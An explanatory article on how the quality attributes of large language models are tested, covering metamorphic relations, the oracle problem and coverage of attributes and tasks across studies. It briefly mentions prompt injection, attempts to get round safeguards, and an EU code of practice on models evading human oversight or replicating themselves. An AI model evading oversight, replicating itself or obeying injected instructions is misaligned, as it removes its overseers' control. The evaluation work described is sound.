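# Testing the Quality Attributes of Large Language Models: What Adversarial Tests Cover and What They Omit

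## Quality attributes and how they are tested without an answer key

Large language models learn statistical patterns from large bodies of text and generate text in reply to requests. A task is a job that people give a model, such as summarising an article, answering a question, or sorting product reviews into favourable and unfavourable. A quality attribute is a property of how well the model performs a task, such as whether it still answers well when a request contains a typing error, or whether its answers change with the age of the person who asks. A model can have an attribute for one task and lack it for another. For example, it may sort misspelled reviews reliably but summarise misspelled articles badly. ISO/IEC 25059, the quality model for AI systems published by the International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2023), is based on the same distinction between tasks and quality.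 An AI system performs one or more tasks, and people can set quality requirements for how well it performs them.

Accuracy is the share of answers that a model gets right. *Machine Learning Testing* (2019), a survey of methods for testing systems that learn from data, calls it correctness and defines it as the probability that the model's output for an input matches the true one. The survey treats correctness as a functional requirement and puts robustness, fairness and efficiency among the non-functional requirements. It measures robustness as the fall in correctness under a perturbation, meaning a deliberate change such as adding typos. Correctness and robustness are kept separate because a less accurate model can be more robust. Suppose one classifier labels 90 of 100 reviews correctly, but only 70 once someone has added typos, while a second labels 60 correctly in both conditions. Correctness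 falls by 0.2 for the first classifier and does not fall for the second, so the second is more robust.

*METAL* (Hyun, Guo and Babar, 2023), a framework for testing language models, covers four attributes that a tester can check from the model's outputs alone. It excludes correctness because that already serves as the main measure of performance.

- Robustness is the ability to react appropriately to abnormal conditions, such as an input full of misspellings.
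- Fairness means that results do not vary significantly with the demographic characteristics of the user. This is a working definition: *Machine Learning Testing* found many competing ones in the literature and no firm consensus.
- Repeatability means that the same input, given again, produces a consistent output. Hyun and colleagues list this attribute under the name of its opposite, non-determinism.
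- Efficiency is the time a model takes to produce an output. A test of it asks whether a perturbation changes that time by more than a set amount.

Repeatability would hardly need testing in most conventional software, but a language model picks each successive piece of text by probability. *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 93 studies, notes that details of hardware and implementation can make outputs differ between runs even at settings that always take the most likely continuation. ISO, which has a second edition of its standard in draft, gives this variability as one reason AI needs its own quality model.

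ISO defines a robust system as one that maintains its level of correctness under any circumstances, so measuring robustness requires knowing the right answers. Hyun and colleagues require only that the output for an altered text be identical to the output for the original. This is much easier to test because the tester doesn't need to know any right answers. But identical outputs don't show that a model is correct, since it can give the same wrong answer to both texts.

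### The oracle problem

Every test needs an oracle, a way to decide whether an output passes. For a review classifier, the natural oracle is an answer key in which a person has marked each review as positive or negative. The oracle problem arises when checking a test's result is impossible or extremely difficult, including when an oracle exists but would take too many resources to use. This definition comes from *Metamorphic Testing* (Chen, Kuo and colleagues, 2018), a review of one way to cope with the problem.

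Language models raise both difficulties. Many different texts could serve as a five-sentence summary of a news article, varying in wording, order and emphasis. A stored reference answer is a poor oracle for this task because a good summary may share few phrases with it. Zheng and colleagues describe correctness in such tasks as context-dependent and partly subjective. Terragni (2026), in *From Untestable to Testable*, adds that human labellers may not agree on what a correct output looks like.

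The cost of labelling is as much a problem as the ambiguity. Failures can be sparse and depend on exact phrasing, so on Terragni's account real confidence often requires tests on millions of inputs, more than anyone can pay people to label. Terragni also points out that teams that trained their own classifiers had to collect labelled examples first and could keep some for testing, while teams that adopt a ready-made language model usually have no labelled examples.

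### Metamorphic relations

Most of the work here concerns an approach that is older than language models. *Metamorphic Testing* (Chen, Cheung and Yiu, 1998), a technical report from the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, argued that testers wasted information by learning only from the cases in which a program failed, and proposed deriving new tests from the cases in which it succeeded. In one of its examples, a faulty search program looks for 25 in the list 4, 6, 10, 15, 18, 25, 40 and correctly returns position 6. Searching next for the neighbours of 25, 18 and 40, exposes the fault, because the program skips an entry whenever it moves to the upper half of the list.

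Another of the report's examples is a program that finds the shortest route between two points in a large network. It has no practical oracle, because nobody can readily confirm that no shorter route exists. But if every link runs both ways, the distance from a to b must equal the distance from b to a. If the program returns two different distances, the tester can tell that it has a fault even without knowing the true distance.

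A rule of this kind is a metamorphic relation. Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, write it as an implication. For two inputs x₁ and x₂ and a system f, it reads:

Rᵢ(x₁, x₂) ⇒ Rₒ(f(x₁), f(x₂))

The tester starts with a source input x₁ and makes a follow-up input x₂ from it. If the input relation Rᵢ holds between x₁ and x₂, then the output relation Rₒ must hold between f(x₁) and f(x₂). If Rₒ does not hold, the test has found a violation.

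For example, sin(π − x) = sin x for every angle x. The input relation is x₂ = π − x₁, and the output relation is equality. A tester can check a program meant to compute sines to a hundred digits without a table of correct values, by running it on 1.234 and π − 1.234 and comparing the results, allowing for rounding.

Zheng and colleagues suggest that replacing a word with a synonym should not change the label a sentiment classifier predicts (positive, neutral or negative). Their source input is "The movie is good" and their follow-up input is "The movie is excellent". If the labels differ, the tester knows something is wrong without having to decide what either label should be.

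The 2018 review by Chen and colleagues requires a metamorphic relation to be a necessary property, one that follows logically from the function the program should compute. The sine identity meets that standard, but the synonym rule cannot be derived from a definition of sentiment, and "excellent" is stronger praise than "good". The difference should not matter with three coarse labels, but if the classifier returned a score from one to ten, it would be reasonable for "excellent" to score higher. Cho and colleagues make much the same point about "great" and "superb", and describe relations in language as more of a guideline than an exact specification. A violation in a language task is therefore evidence of a fault but not proof.

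A relation can require something other than equal outputs. Equivalence is the most common output relation in the catalogue that Cho and colleagues compiled, followed by difference. For example, inserting a negation into a review should change its sentiment. Other relations specify the direction of the change, so putting a review's nouns and adjectives in capitals should make its sentiment stronger. According to the 2018 review, a relation needs more than one distinct input. Running a model repeatedly on an unchanged text therefore falls outside the strict definition, but Hyun and colleagues include it by counting "no perturbation" as a kind of perturbation.

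### One product review, two tests

Zheng and colleagues divide a metamorphic test into four steps: choose a source input, transform it into a follow-up input, run the system on both, and check whether the outputs have the expected relation. One of the Amazon reviews that Hyun and colleagues used can go through all four steps.

The first attribute is robustness. The source input is the review "A well-made product, does what it [sic] supposed to do". The perturbation swaps neighbouring letters, so that "made" becomes "maed", "does" becomes "dose" and "supposed" becomes "supposde". The tester then runs the model on each version with the same instruction, to analyse the sentiment. Cho and colleagues insist on keeping the instruction fixed because the outputs are not comparable otherwise. Hyun and colleagues also opened a new session for every request, so that an earlier version of a text could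 not influence the reply to a later one. In their example, the model labels both versions positive, so the relation "the labels are equal" holds.

Another review in the same study went the other way. "Nothing - All good for purpose." received a positive label. After the deletion of several letters had turned it into "Nohin! All od fr purpe", the label was negative, which is a violation. (Whether a human reader would do better with that text is a fair question, and violations that a careful human would not blame on the model, or false alarms, are a standing difficulty of the method.)

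For fairness, the source input can be the same review of a well-made product. The perturbation keeps the review's wording and adds a sentence giving the reviewer's gender, age group, race or sexual orientation. Hyun and colleagues prepared 21 such descriptions, so one review yields 21 follow-up inputs. The model labels the original review and all 21 versions, and the relation requires every label to be the same. The model violates the relation if, for example, it labels the review positive on its own but neutral when the added sentence attributes it to an elderly person.

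Its meaning depends on the other 20 results. If the label turns neutral for every group, the more likely explanation is that any extra sentence disturbs the model, which is a robustness problem. If the label turns neutral for the elderly but stays positive for the young, that points to unequal treatment. Telling these cases apart requires comparing the follow-up outputs with one another, not just with the source output.

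### Comparators and the violation rate

The comparator is the procedure that decides whether two outputs count as equivalent. The outputs in these examples were labels, so an exact match was enough to check the relation. Exact matching does not work for free text, because "the answer is unknown" and "the passage does not say" mean the same thing but share almost no words. Researchers commonly use a second, smaller language model to score how close two texts are in meaning, and treat them as equivalent if the score is above a set threshold.

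The choice of similarity threshold affects which outputs count as faults. Cho and colleagues started from 0.6, examined preliminary pairs of outputs by hand, and settled on the values that retained 75% of the genuine faults. The final threshold was 0.8 for relations that require equivalence, while relations that require a difference needed a score below 0.4. A pair of answers with a similarity of 0.7 would therefore pass an equivalence test at the original threshold and fail it at the final one, with no change in the model under test. Terragni accordingly says that the similarity score has become part of the oracle.

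The violation rate, which Hyun and colleagues call the attack success rate, is the number of violations divided by the number of tests. In their example, ten relations applied to 100 inputs make 1,000 tests, and if 200 of those end in violations, the rate is 0.2.

Very different patterns can produce that figure. Each of the ten relations might fail on 20 of the 100 inputs, which would suggest a mild, general weakness. Alternatively, two relations might fail on all 100 inputs while the other eight never fail, which would suggest two specific defects or perhaps two badly designed relations. Cho and colleagues, who call the same quantity the failure rate, ran about 560,000 tests with 36 relations on three models from 2023 and 2024, including a version of GPT-4. The average rate was 18%, and the rates for single relations ranged from 0% to 80%. Two violation rates are therefore comparable only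 if they come from the same relations, inputs and comparator.

### Hostile inputs and ordinary noise

The name "attack success rate" suggests an attacker, and much of this literature calls its altered inputs adversarial. The term covers both hostile inputs, designed to make the model fail, and ordinary noise such as typos, stray spaces and odd synonyms. Hyun and colleagues call their letter-swapped review an adversarial example, although a customer could make the same typing error by accident. ISO distinguishes adversarial inputs from unseen, biased and invalid ones, and expects a robust system to cope with all of them. *Machine Learning Testing* reserves "adversarial robustness" for perturbations that are hard to detect.

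The difference affects how widely a result applies. That survey calls a model locally robust at an input x if every altered input x′ within some small distance of x receives the same output. This has the form of a metamorphic relation, with closeness as the input relation and equality as the output relation, but it covers every nearby input, while a test with ten random typos samples only ten. Such a test can give a reasonable idea of how the model handles careless typing, but very little idea of what a determined person would find by searching for an alteration that changes the output.

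### Why a pass does not show that an answer is correct

Cho and colleagues took their source inputs from datasets that already had answer keys, so they could check how often the metamorphic relations missed wrong answers. They compared the result of each relation with whether the source output was correct according to the key.

| | Source answer right | Source answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Relation held | about 53% of tests | about 27% |
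| Relation violated | about 11% | about 10% |

In about 27% of tests, then, the relation held although the source answer was wrong. These tests made up roughly a third of all passes. The models are old, and the 27% figure probably overstates the problem even for them. The rate was highest, at 57%, for naming the relation between two entities in a text, where several answers can be right and the researchers had picked one at random as the key. For sentiment analysis it was 13%. But a model of any age that misreads a text will often misread a paraphrase of it in the same way, so wrong answers can be perfectly consistent.

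The 11% in the lower row is the method's main benefit. In these cases the source answer matched the key, but the relation still failed, most likely because the model answered the follow-up input incorrectly (some of these violations will have been false alarms). A violation does not by itself show which answer is wrong. For example, GPT-4 judged a statement to be neutral with respect to a text, then judged that the text implied it once the input had been paraphrased. Both verdicts could not be right, and a human reader had to determine that the first was correct.

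Chen and colleagues state in their 2018 review that metamorphic relations are necessary properties but not sufficient ones. A program that returned 0.5 for every angle would always satisfy sin(π − x) = sin x. Likewise, a classifier that answered "positive" to every review would pass both tests of the well-made product and every other test that requires an unchanged label. To catch it, a tester needs a relation that requires the label to change, such as the one for an inserted negation.

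## Which attributes and tasks existing studies test

In December 2023, Hyun and colleagues argued that earlier tests of language models covered too few quality attributes, and that each test suited particular tasks and was hard to extend to others. Other researchers' counts of what tests cover show that the range of tasks has since grown a great deal. The range of attributes has grown less, and robustness still gets the most attention.

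Hyun and colleagues reviewed earlier work and found similar limits in ready-made test datasets and in attack generators, which are programs that alter texts automatically. All six datasets they examined measured accuracy, and only one, AdvGLUE, also measured robustness. The cost of labelling limits the size of such datasets. Attack generators avoid that cost, but each produced only certain perturbations, such as synonym replacements, and most tested robustness alone.

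An earlier and much broader project, *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (HELM; Liang, Bommasani and colleagues, 2022), measured several attributes across several tasks for 30 models. Hyun and colleagues objected that HELM surveyed existing benchmarks and did not provide a framework others could run. This objection seems too harsh, since Liang and colleagues released a modular toolkit to which anyone can add models, metrics and test data.

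Hyun and colleagues left out explainability, security and privacy, which surveys they relied on had listed as necessary attributes for generative AI, because a tester cannot check them from a model's outputs alone. A security test may involve planting corrupted examples in the training data, and a privacy review may need people to examine how developers trained and deployed the model. Judging an explanation may require background knowledge that the output does not contain. Liang and colleagues similarly kept only the attributes they could measure just by sending a model text and reading the reply, without assumptions about how it was built or what larger system it belonged to.

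### HELM's matrix of metrics and tasks

HELM is the clearest example of a coverage matrix, a table of attributes against tasks that marks which pairs someone has tested. Its rows are 16 scenarios, each combining a task with a subject area and a language, such as summarising news articles in English. Its columns are seven groups of metrics. Liang and colleagues measured 98 of the 112 pairs. Before HELM, the average model had results for only 17.9% of the scenarios, and the original publications for two prominent models, Google's T5 and an early Anthropic model, had no datasets in common. HELM raised the average to 96.0%.

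Grouped by task, the matrix shows how many scenarios have a measurement for each attribute:

| Task | Scenarios | Accuracy | Calibration | Robustness | Fairness | Bias | Toxicity | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 5 | 5 | 9 |
| Information retrieval | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Summarisation | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Classification | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
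| All | 16 | 16 | 14 | 14 | 14 | 12 | 12 | 16 |

A model is calibrated if its probabilities match how often it is right. For example, of 1,000 sentences that it labels toxic with probability 0.7, about 700 should be toxic. Fairness in HELM refers to whether a model does a task less accurately for one group than for another. Bias refers to the wording of generated text, whatever the task, such as whether it mentions men more often than women.

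The 14 missing pairs have two causes. Eight belong to four multiple-choice scenarios, in which the model only selects an option and writes no text that could be checked for bias or toxicity. These eight pairs cannot be tested without changing the scenarios.

The other six are in summarisation, and these are real gaps. HELM scores a summary against a stored reference, and when the article is perturbed it is often unclear how the reference should change. If a perturbation puts a different name or dialect into a news story, for example, the ideal summary might change too, and HELM has no reference for the new version. Liang and colleagues doubted that the measurements would be valid, so they limited their robustness and fairness perturbations to classification, question answering and information retrieval. Hyun and colleagues later tested the robustness of summarisation without a reference,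 by comparing the summaries of the original and perturbed articles with each other. The gap therefore came from HELM's choice of oracle rather than from summarisation itself.

A filled cell can also cover less than it seems to. In all 14 scenarios in the robustness column, HELM tests whether a model keeps its answer when a perturbation, such as a common misspelling, preserves the meaning. It tests whether the model changes its answer when the meaning changes in only two of them, a set of yes-or-no questions and a set of film reviews. Writing such changes automatically is difficult, so Liang and colleagues relied on altered examples that the makers of those two datasets had written by hand. In the other 12 scenarios, the robustness test would not show that a model had overlooked a word that reverses the right answer.

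HELM does not test robustness against a determined attacker, because searching for the worst perturbation takes many queries to each model. It also does not test robustness to new kinds of data, because measuring that requires information about what the model trained on. Its fairness perturbations cover race, gender in two categories, and one contrast between dialects. For religion, disability and nationality, HELM reports differences in accuracy only where a dataset already had the necessary labels.

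The results in HELM give testers good reason not to guess the missing cells from their neighbours, even though its models are long out of date. Liang and colleagues found that accuracy, robustness and fairness were strongly correlated across models, but there were large exceptions. A model from Microsoft and Nvidia had the third-highest accuracy on a set of questions about stories, at 72.6%, but fell to 38.9% when scored on its worst result across perturbed versions of the questions.

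Gaps also exist because testing takes money and computing time. The whole evaluation took over 17 million queries, about $38,000 in fees for commercial models and roughly 19,500 hours of processor time for open models. A metric that needs only the original outputs, such as toxicity, adds little to these totals. Testing robustness or fairness requires at least one follow-up input for every source input, which at least doubles the number of queries for a scenario.

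### How far the range of tasks has grown

Cho and colleagues found metamorphic relations for 24 tasks, compared with the six tasks in HELM. They searched Google Scholar for papers on metamorphic testing of language systems from 1998, when the method first appeared, to June 2024. The search returned 1,024 papers. After screening these and following up their references, they had 44 papers, all from 2018 or later, that defined 191 distinct relations.

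The relations are spread unevenly across tasks. Question answering has 54 across the four forms the catalogue distinguishes (with an accompanying text, without one, yes-or-no, and multiple-choice), sentiment analysis has 32, translation has 24, and summarisation has 17. Four tasks have only one each, including stance detection, which means judging whether two texts agree. The task counts add up to more than the total of 191 relations because some relations apply to several tasks. Deleting characters at random, for example, is listed under six.

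Cho and colleagues warn that these figures do not measure how well researchers have studied a task. The 32 relations for sentiment analysis come from only four papers, one of which contributed 20, while the 24 for translation come from 14 studies.

The catalogue also covers all kinds of language systems, including older ones built for a single task. When Cho and colleagues wrote, they knew of only one earlier work, by Hyun and colleagues, that had applied metamorphic testing to large language models on such tasks. The 24 relations for translation therefore show that methods for testing translation exist, but they give little evidence of whether anyone has used them on a current model. Since many of the relations need only a text to alter, however, applying them to current models should be fairly easy.

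That catalogue covers only tasks with natural language as both input and output, so it excludes program code. Asgari, de Koning and colleagues (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Deep Code Models*, reviewed 45 studies of models that read or write code. A typical test replaces a "for" loop with an equivalent "while" loop, or renames a variable, and checks that the model's prediction about the program stays the same. Asgari and colleagues urged researchers to extend such tests to generating, completing and repairing code, and to detecting malware and memory faults. They also called for metamorphic relations designed for particular tasks, because a relation that suits one task may be useless for another.

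Zheng and colleagues, whose search ran to the end of April 2026, describe metamorphic tests of all three of the first group. One framework for program repair has nine relations, which alter single tokens, statements or whole blocks of code. For code generation, several studies reword the request and check that the resulting programs still behave alike. (The two reviews had different scopes, so this is not all growth within a year.)

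The survey by Zheng and colleagues also covers tasks well outside the standard list. Researchers have tested models that assign diagnostic codes to clinical notes by adding typos and removing words, as happens in real notes. Others have tested models on eight kinds of manufacturing work, on turning questions into database queries, and on generating images from text. One study gave 60 models the questions from 30 certification exams in software testing, then reworded the questions and added irrelevant options to see whether the models understood the material or had memorised it. The survey puts conversations and software agents, which carry out a task in several steps, under their own heading.

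Hyun and colleagues' complaint about tasks is therefore much weaker than it was, though it is still true that few studies test many tasks at once. Anyone who wants to know how one model behaves across ten tasks still has to combine results from different papers, which generally use different models, relations and comparators.

### Which attributes get the attention

In *A Software Engineering Perspective on Testing Large Language Models*, Hudson, Jit and colleagues (2024) classified the 76 benchmarks in OpenCompass by the property each set out to test. OpenCompass was then the most popular collection of public benchmarks they could find on GitHub. Seventy-four of the benchmarks tested correctness, one tested fairness and one tested robustness. None was dedicated to privacy, security, efficiency or interpretability.

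Hudson and colleagues point out that benchmarks for those attributes exist outside the collection. The ratio of 74 to 2 also exaggerates the imbalance because a tester can often reuse a correctness benchmark for other attributes. The yes-or-no questions in HELM come from BoolQ, an ordinary question-answering dataset, and Liang and colleagues perturbed them to test robustness and fairness as well as accuracy. The count is good evidence of what benchmark makers intended to test, but weaker evidence of what their benchmarks can be used to test.

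Coverage is even narrower for code. All 45 studies that Asgari and colleagues reviewed test only robustness, not fairness or any other attribute. This may be partly because they set out to examine how metamorphic testing measures robustness, so a paper on another attribute would have been an odd fit. But they also searched for metamorphic tests of code models in general, and they regard the missing attributes as a real gap that the method could fill. Security, for example, also matters to people who use code. In one study they cite, about 40% of the programs that GitHub Copilot generated had security vulnerabilities. A model could be robust to changes in variable names and still produce the same vulnerability each time.

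Zheng and colleagues found a wider spread. They searched five databases and Google Scholar, kept 135 papers after a first screening and 76 after a closer reading, and added 17 by following references, for a total of 93. Of these, 70 test language models and 34 use language models to help with metamorphic testing, so 11 do both. Within the 70, they classed 63 by the attribute or type of system that each one addresses, under five headings:

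- factual hallucination, meaning plausible statements that are false
- fairness and bias
- robustness and consistency
- code generation and repair
- agents and dialogue

The survey discusses ten works under hallucination, thirteen under fairness, about seventeen under robustness and a similar number under code. Some works appear under more than one heading. Much of the work on code also concerns robustness, and counting it there would put robustness well ahead. But fairness and hallucination have become established subjects since 2023.

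The five headings do not include privacy, efficiency or explainability. Hyun and colleagues' own framework is one of the few in the survey that tests response time. The headings also mix attributes with tasks. Robustness is an attribute and code repair is a task, so a study of whether a repair tool withstands renamed variables belongs under both. Readers therefore cannot tell from the number of papers under each heading which attributes researchers have tested for which tasks.

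The survey also takes in only work that uses metamorphic relations, and so leaves out most tests with an answer key or a human judge. Software tools offer a different sample. Helmer, Stein and colleagues, in *Coverage of LLM Trustworthiness Metrics in the Current Tool Landscape*, started from a catalogue kept by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), added metrics and tools from other searches in April 2025, and ended with 43 metrics for monitoring language models in use and 23 tools. They sorted the metrics by the OECD's objectives for trustworthy AI:

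| Objective | Metrics that can measure it |
|---|---|
| Robustness | 28 |
| Performance | 20 |
| Safety | 14 |
| Explainability | 10 |
| Human agency and control | 9 |
| Fairness | 8 |
| Transparency | 7 |
| Privacy | 4 |
| Data governance and traceability | 0 |
| Digital security | 0 |
| Environmental sustainability | 0 |

A metric can count towards several objectives, and two metrics count towards every objective in the table that has any. Both use a second language model to judge answers. One of them, G-Eval, applies whatever criteria the tester writes, so it can assess privacy as easily as politeness. Excluding these two leaves only two metrics for privacy and six for fairness.

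No tool contained all or nearly all of the metrics. Four of the 23 tools covered eight metrics each, so Helmer and colleagues expect people who want broad coverage to need several tools. The most common check was for toxic language, which nine tools included. The next most common were four checks found in six tools each, including those for leaked information and for prompt injection (instructions hidden in a text to make a model misbehave). More generally, researchers and toolmakers test heavily for resistance to misuse.

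Helmer and colleagues count 11 of the 43 metrics as missing from all 23 tools, including whether an agent calls the right tool, whether it reaches its goal, and whether a model flatters its user. This count is probably too high. They cite the documentation of Ragas for the first two of these metrics and that of Giskard for the third. Both are among the 23 tools, but the list of what each tool covers does not credit them with these metrics.

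### How the choice of list changes the gaps

Which attributes look neglected depends largely on whose list one uses, because the same test can count towards different attributes. Hallucination is the best example. Hudson and colleagues treat it as part of correctness, because a made-up fact is a wrong answer. Helmer and colleagues count it towards robustness, and say its popularity as a research subject is one reason robustness leads their table. Zheng and colleagues list it separately. *The Scales of Justitia*, a survey of safety tests by Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), puts false statements under truthfulness, which it lists alongside toxicity, robustness, ethics, and bias and fairness.

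The zero for digital security in the table from Helmer and colleagues has a similar explanation. Six of their tools check for prompt injection, which most people would call a security matter, but Helmer and colleagues mention it in connection with safety. Environmental sustainability is also missing from their table because no metric for monitoring a model in use addressed it. However, Liang and colleagues had reported environmental impact in 2022 for those models whose developers had published enough about the training.

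Two lists may use the same word for different attributes. Liu and colleagues use "robustness" mainly to mean staying safe under attack, including attempts to get round a model's safeguards. Hyun and colleagues use it to mean that typos and synonyms should not change the output. A model could be robust in one sense but not the other.

HELM scores the worst accuracy across the versions of a question, so a model that is consistently wrong scores zero, although it would pass the relation that Hyun and colleagues use. This makes HELM's measure closer to ISO's definition of robustness. Under a strict reading of that definition, many published robustness tests measure consistency instead, and those cells of the matrix would be empty.

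The gaps would also be different if the list of attributes were based on regulators' concerns. The code of practice that accompanies the European Union's AI Act covers, among other things, whether a model can evade human oversight or replicate itself, and none of the lists above has a heading for either.

A fair comparison of coverage requires a stated definition and measure for each attribute. The numbers from different reviews cannot simply be added, because the same test may appear in two of them under different names.

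### A combined matrix

With that caution, the table below combines the counts for five kinds of task. "Yes" means that at least one of the works above ran or recorded a test of that attribute on that task, and a dash means that none did.

| Attribute | Classification | Question answering | Summarisation | Translation | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Fairness | yes | yes | left out | not searched for | none found |
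| Factuality | does not apply | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Calibration | yes | yes | left out | – | – |
| Repeatability | yes | yes | yes | – | – |
| Efficiency | yes | yes | yes | – | – |

Robustness is the only attribute with a test for every task. The fairness row has gaps for summarisation, translation and code, for different reasons. For summarisation, Liang and colleagues left fairness out because they doubted the measurement, and Hyun and colleagues because they saw no established link between the attribute and the task. The gap for translation arises because Cho and colleagues excluded papers that test only fairness or bias, so their catalogue would omit any such work. For code, Asgari and colleagues reviewed 45 papers and found nothing on fairness. This is better evidence of a real gap, though their focus on robustness weakens it.

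The catalogue's exclusion was also incomplete. It still has relations that swap names and pronouns, or replace gendered words with those of another gender, and require the output to stay the same. These may have been intended to test robustness, but a tester could run them unchanged to check whether a model treats men and women alike.

The entries for factuality are based on different kinds of tests. For summaries, one established method has a language model extract every claim from the text and calculate the share that is correct. For translation, hallucination means fluent output unrelated to the original sentence. The entry for code comes from database queries, where a model may refer to a table that does not exist or write a query that runs but answers a different question from the one the user asked.

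A "yes" also doesn't show how much work supports it. Robustness for code has 45 studies, while repeatability for summarisation has only one framework here. Two entries in the same column rarely come from the same experiment. One exception is the study of diagnostic codes for clinical notes, which tested both robustness, with typos and missing words, and fairness, by removing or changing the patient's demographic details. Testing both in one study is more useful than testing them in separate papers because it shows whether the same model is weak in both respects on the same notes.

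Privacy has no row because none of the works ties it to a task. The privacy metrics that Helmer and colleagues list, such as a check for disclosed information, apply to any output. But that check would need to detect very different information in a summary of a medical record than in an answer to a trivia question.

### Coverage of languages

A coverage matrix should arguably have a third dimension, for language. All 16 of HELM's core scenarios are in English, and Liang and colleagues acknowledge this as an omission. They did include several varieties of English, and the results suggest that performance can vary substantially between them. The model that did best on a collection of tweets needed 1.506 bits per byte to predict those in White English and 2.114 for those in African American English, where a lower figure means better prediction. If a model's performance can differ that much within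 one language, its results in English are a poor guide to its performance in other languages.

The later reviews do little to fill this gap. Cho and colleagues and Zheng and colleagues both excluded papers not written in English, which probably removed some tests of other languages, although English papers can report tests in any language. For each study, Zheng and colleagues recorded the models, datasets, transformations and metrics, but not the language of the inputs. Their survey does mention work on Chinese models in manufacturing, and Hyun and colleagues cite an earlier study that derived its relations from thousands of real spam messages in English and Chinese, but these examples don't show how many studies tested each language.

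Translating a test is not always enough to extend it to another language. Several relations in Cho and colleagues' catalogue change capital letters, which is impossible in a script without capitals. Others swap neighbouring letters to imitate typing errors, and people who type in Chinese make different errors. The relation that a typing error should not change the answer applies to any language, but someone who knows the language has to write the perturbation.

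Programming languages raise the same difficulty. According to Zheng and colleagues, the tests that Asgari and colleagues reviewed mostly cover Java, Python, and C and C++. Asgari and colleagues want tests for JavaScript, C#, PHP, Go, Rust and Haskell, among others, and recommend relations that do not depend on any one language's grammar. Such relations are hard to write, as their own example of turning a "for" loop into a "while" loop shows. The rule works in Java, but Haskell has neither loop built in, so a tester would need a different perturbation to test the same thing.

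## METAL's shared templates for four attributes and six tasks

Most entries in the combined coverage matrix come from separate studies, each with its own relations and comparator. METAL, a framework that Hyun and colleagues released in 2023, tests 21 attribute-task pairs with a single set of definitions. Liang and colleagues had measured more attributes a year earlier, but they used a separate metric for each attribute and an answer key for most of them. Hyun and colleagues describe METAL's templates as the first attempt to formally define such measures with high coverage of both attributes and tasks.

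### The parts of a relation

METAL assembles its metamorphic relations from six kinds of part:

- a model M, which takes two texts (an input and a prompt) and returns a third
- an input, such as a product review
- a prompt, the instruction that sets the task, such as a request to summarise the text in five sentences
- a perturbation P, a function that turns one text into another
- a distance function D, which takes two texts and returns a number
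- a relational operator: =, ≠, <, ≤, > or ≥

A relation template is a formula with blanks for these parts. For example, a tester can fill in GPT-3.5 as the model, an instruction to analyse sentiment as the prompt, letter-swapping as the perturbation and "=" as the operator. A program can then check the resulting relation on any review. Replacing letter-swapping with a function that adds spaces gives another relation, and five templates yield hundreds of relations this way.

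### The five templates

In the formulas below, i is the input, p is the prompt, O is the set of outputs for all the follow-up inputs, and α is a threshold the tester chooses.

| Template | Formula | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | M(i, p) = M(P(i), p) | Swapping letters in a review leaves its sentiment label unchanged |
| Discrepancy | M(i, p) ≠ M(P(i), p) | Changing "he" to "she" changes the answer to a question about someone's gender |
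| Set equivalence | M(i, p) = o for every o in O | A comment gets the same toxicity label for users from 21 demographic groups |
| Distance | D(M(i, p), M(P(i), p)) ≤ α | Replacing words with synonyms leaves the summary of an article close in meaning |
| Set distance | D(M(i, p), o) ≤ α for every o in O | Repeated answers to one question all stay close to the original answer |

Only the discrepancy template exposes a classifier that always answers "positive", but it needs a perturbation that should change the sentiment. Replacing "large" with "small" in "The large box arrived on time" reverses the meaning of a word but gives no reason for the sentiment to change, so reporting an unchanged label as a failure would be a false alarm.

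The distance template extends the scheme to free text. METAL scores similarity in meaning on a scale where 1 means identical, and the distance is 1 minus that score. Requiring a similarity of at least 0.6 is therefore the same as requiring a distance of at most 0.4.

The two set templates compare each follow-up output with the source output, but not with the other follow-up outputs. When the outputs are labels, a pass still means that the follow-up outputs match one another, since they all equal the source output. For free text, the missing comparison can matter a good deal. The answers for young and elderly users might each be within 0.4 of the original answer but much further than that from each other, and a fairness test should arguably detect that difference.

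Efficiency and fairness fit METAL's notation only loosely. The efficiency tests use the distance template with the difference in response time as D, but METAL defines D as a function of two texts, and response time can't be computed from the texts alone. The fairness tests put the sentence describing the user in the prompt, although P in the formulas alters the input. The tests still run, but a framework built strictly from the formulas could not reproduce them.

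### Which pairs the templates cover

METAL's own coverage matrix shows which template tests each pair:

| Task | Robustness | Fairness | Repeatability | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment analysis | equivalence, discrepancy | set equivalence | set equivalence | distance |
| Toxicity detection | equivalence, discrepancy | set equivalence | set equivalence | distance |
| News classification | equivalence, discrepancy | – | set equivalence | distance |
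| Question answering | distance | set distance | set distance | distance |
| Summarisation | distance | – | set distance | distance |
| Information retrieval | distance | – | set distance | distance |

The templates depend more on the form of the output than on the task. The three tasks that produce labels share one set of templates, and the three that produce free text share another, apart from the gaps under fairness.

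Hyun and colleagues explain those gaps by saying they found an established link between fairness and only three of their tasks, and that confirming one for the others is challenging. They also suggest that the effect of a user's region might matter less if it changed a news story's label from business to society than if it decided whether a comment counted as toxic.

METAL cites the HELM survey for the link, but HELM does not support leaving out information retrieval. Liang and colleagues measured fairness in both of their retrieval scenarios and in a mixed collection of classification tasks, though not in one about news. They left it out for summarisation because of doubts about validity, not because they thought unfair summaries harmless. In METAL's defence, its "information retrieval" means listing the top ten pieces of information in a given text, while HELM's means ranking passages for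 a search query, so a link for one does not necessarily hold for the other.

The argument from consequences works reasonably well for news labels, but for summaries it depends on what the model is summarising. Rickman (2025), in *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, took the care records of 617 older people in London, made a copy of each with the person's gender swapped, and had several models summarise both versions. Summaries from Meta's Llama 3 showed no significant differences. Summaries from Google's Gemma focused more on men's physical and mental health and more often played down women's needs. Care services go to people according to need, so a difference in emphasis could affect who receives help.

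Rickman also addressed the worry about validity by excluding records that mentioned domestic violence or sex-specific body parts, because swapping the gender in them would have changed the situation as well as the person. This limits which records a tester can use, but it makes the comparison fair.

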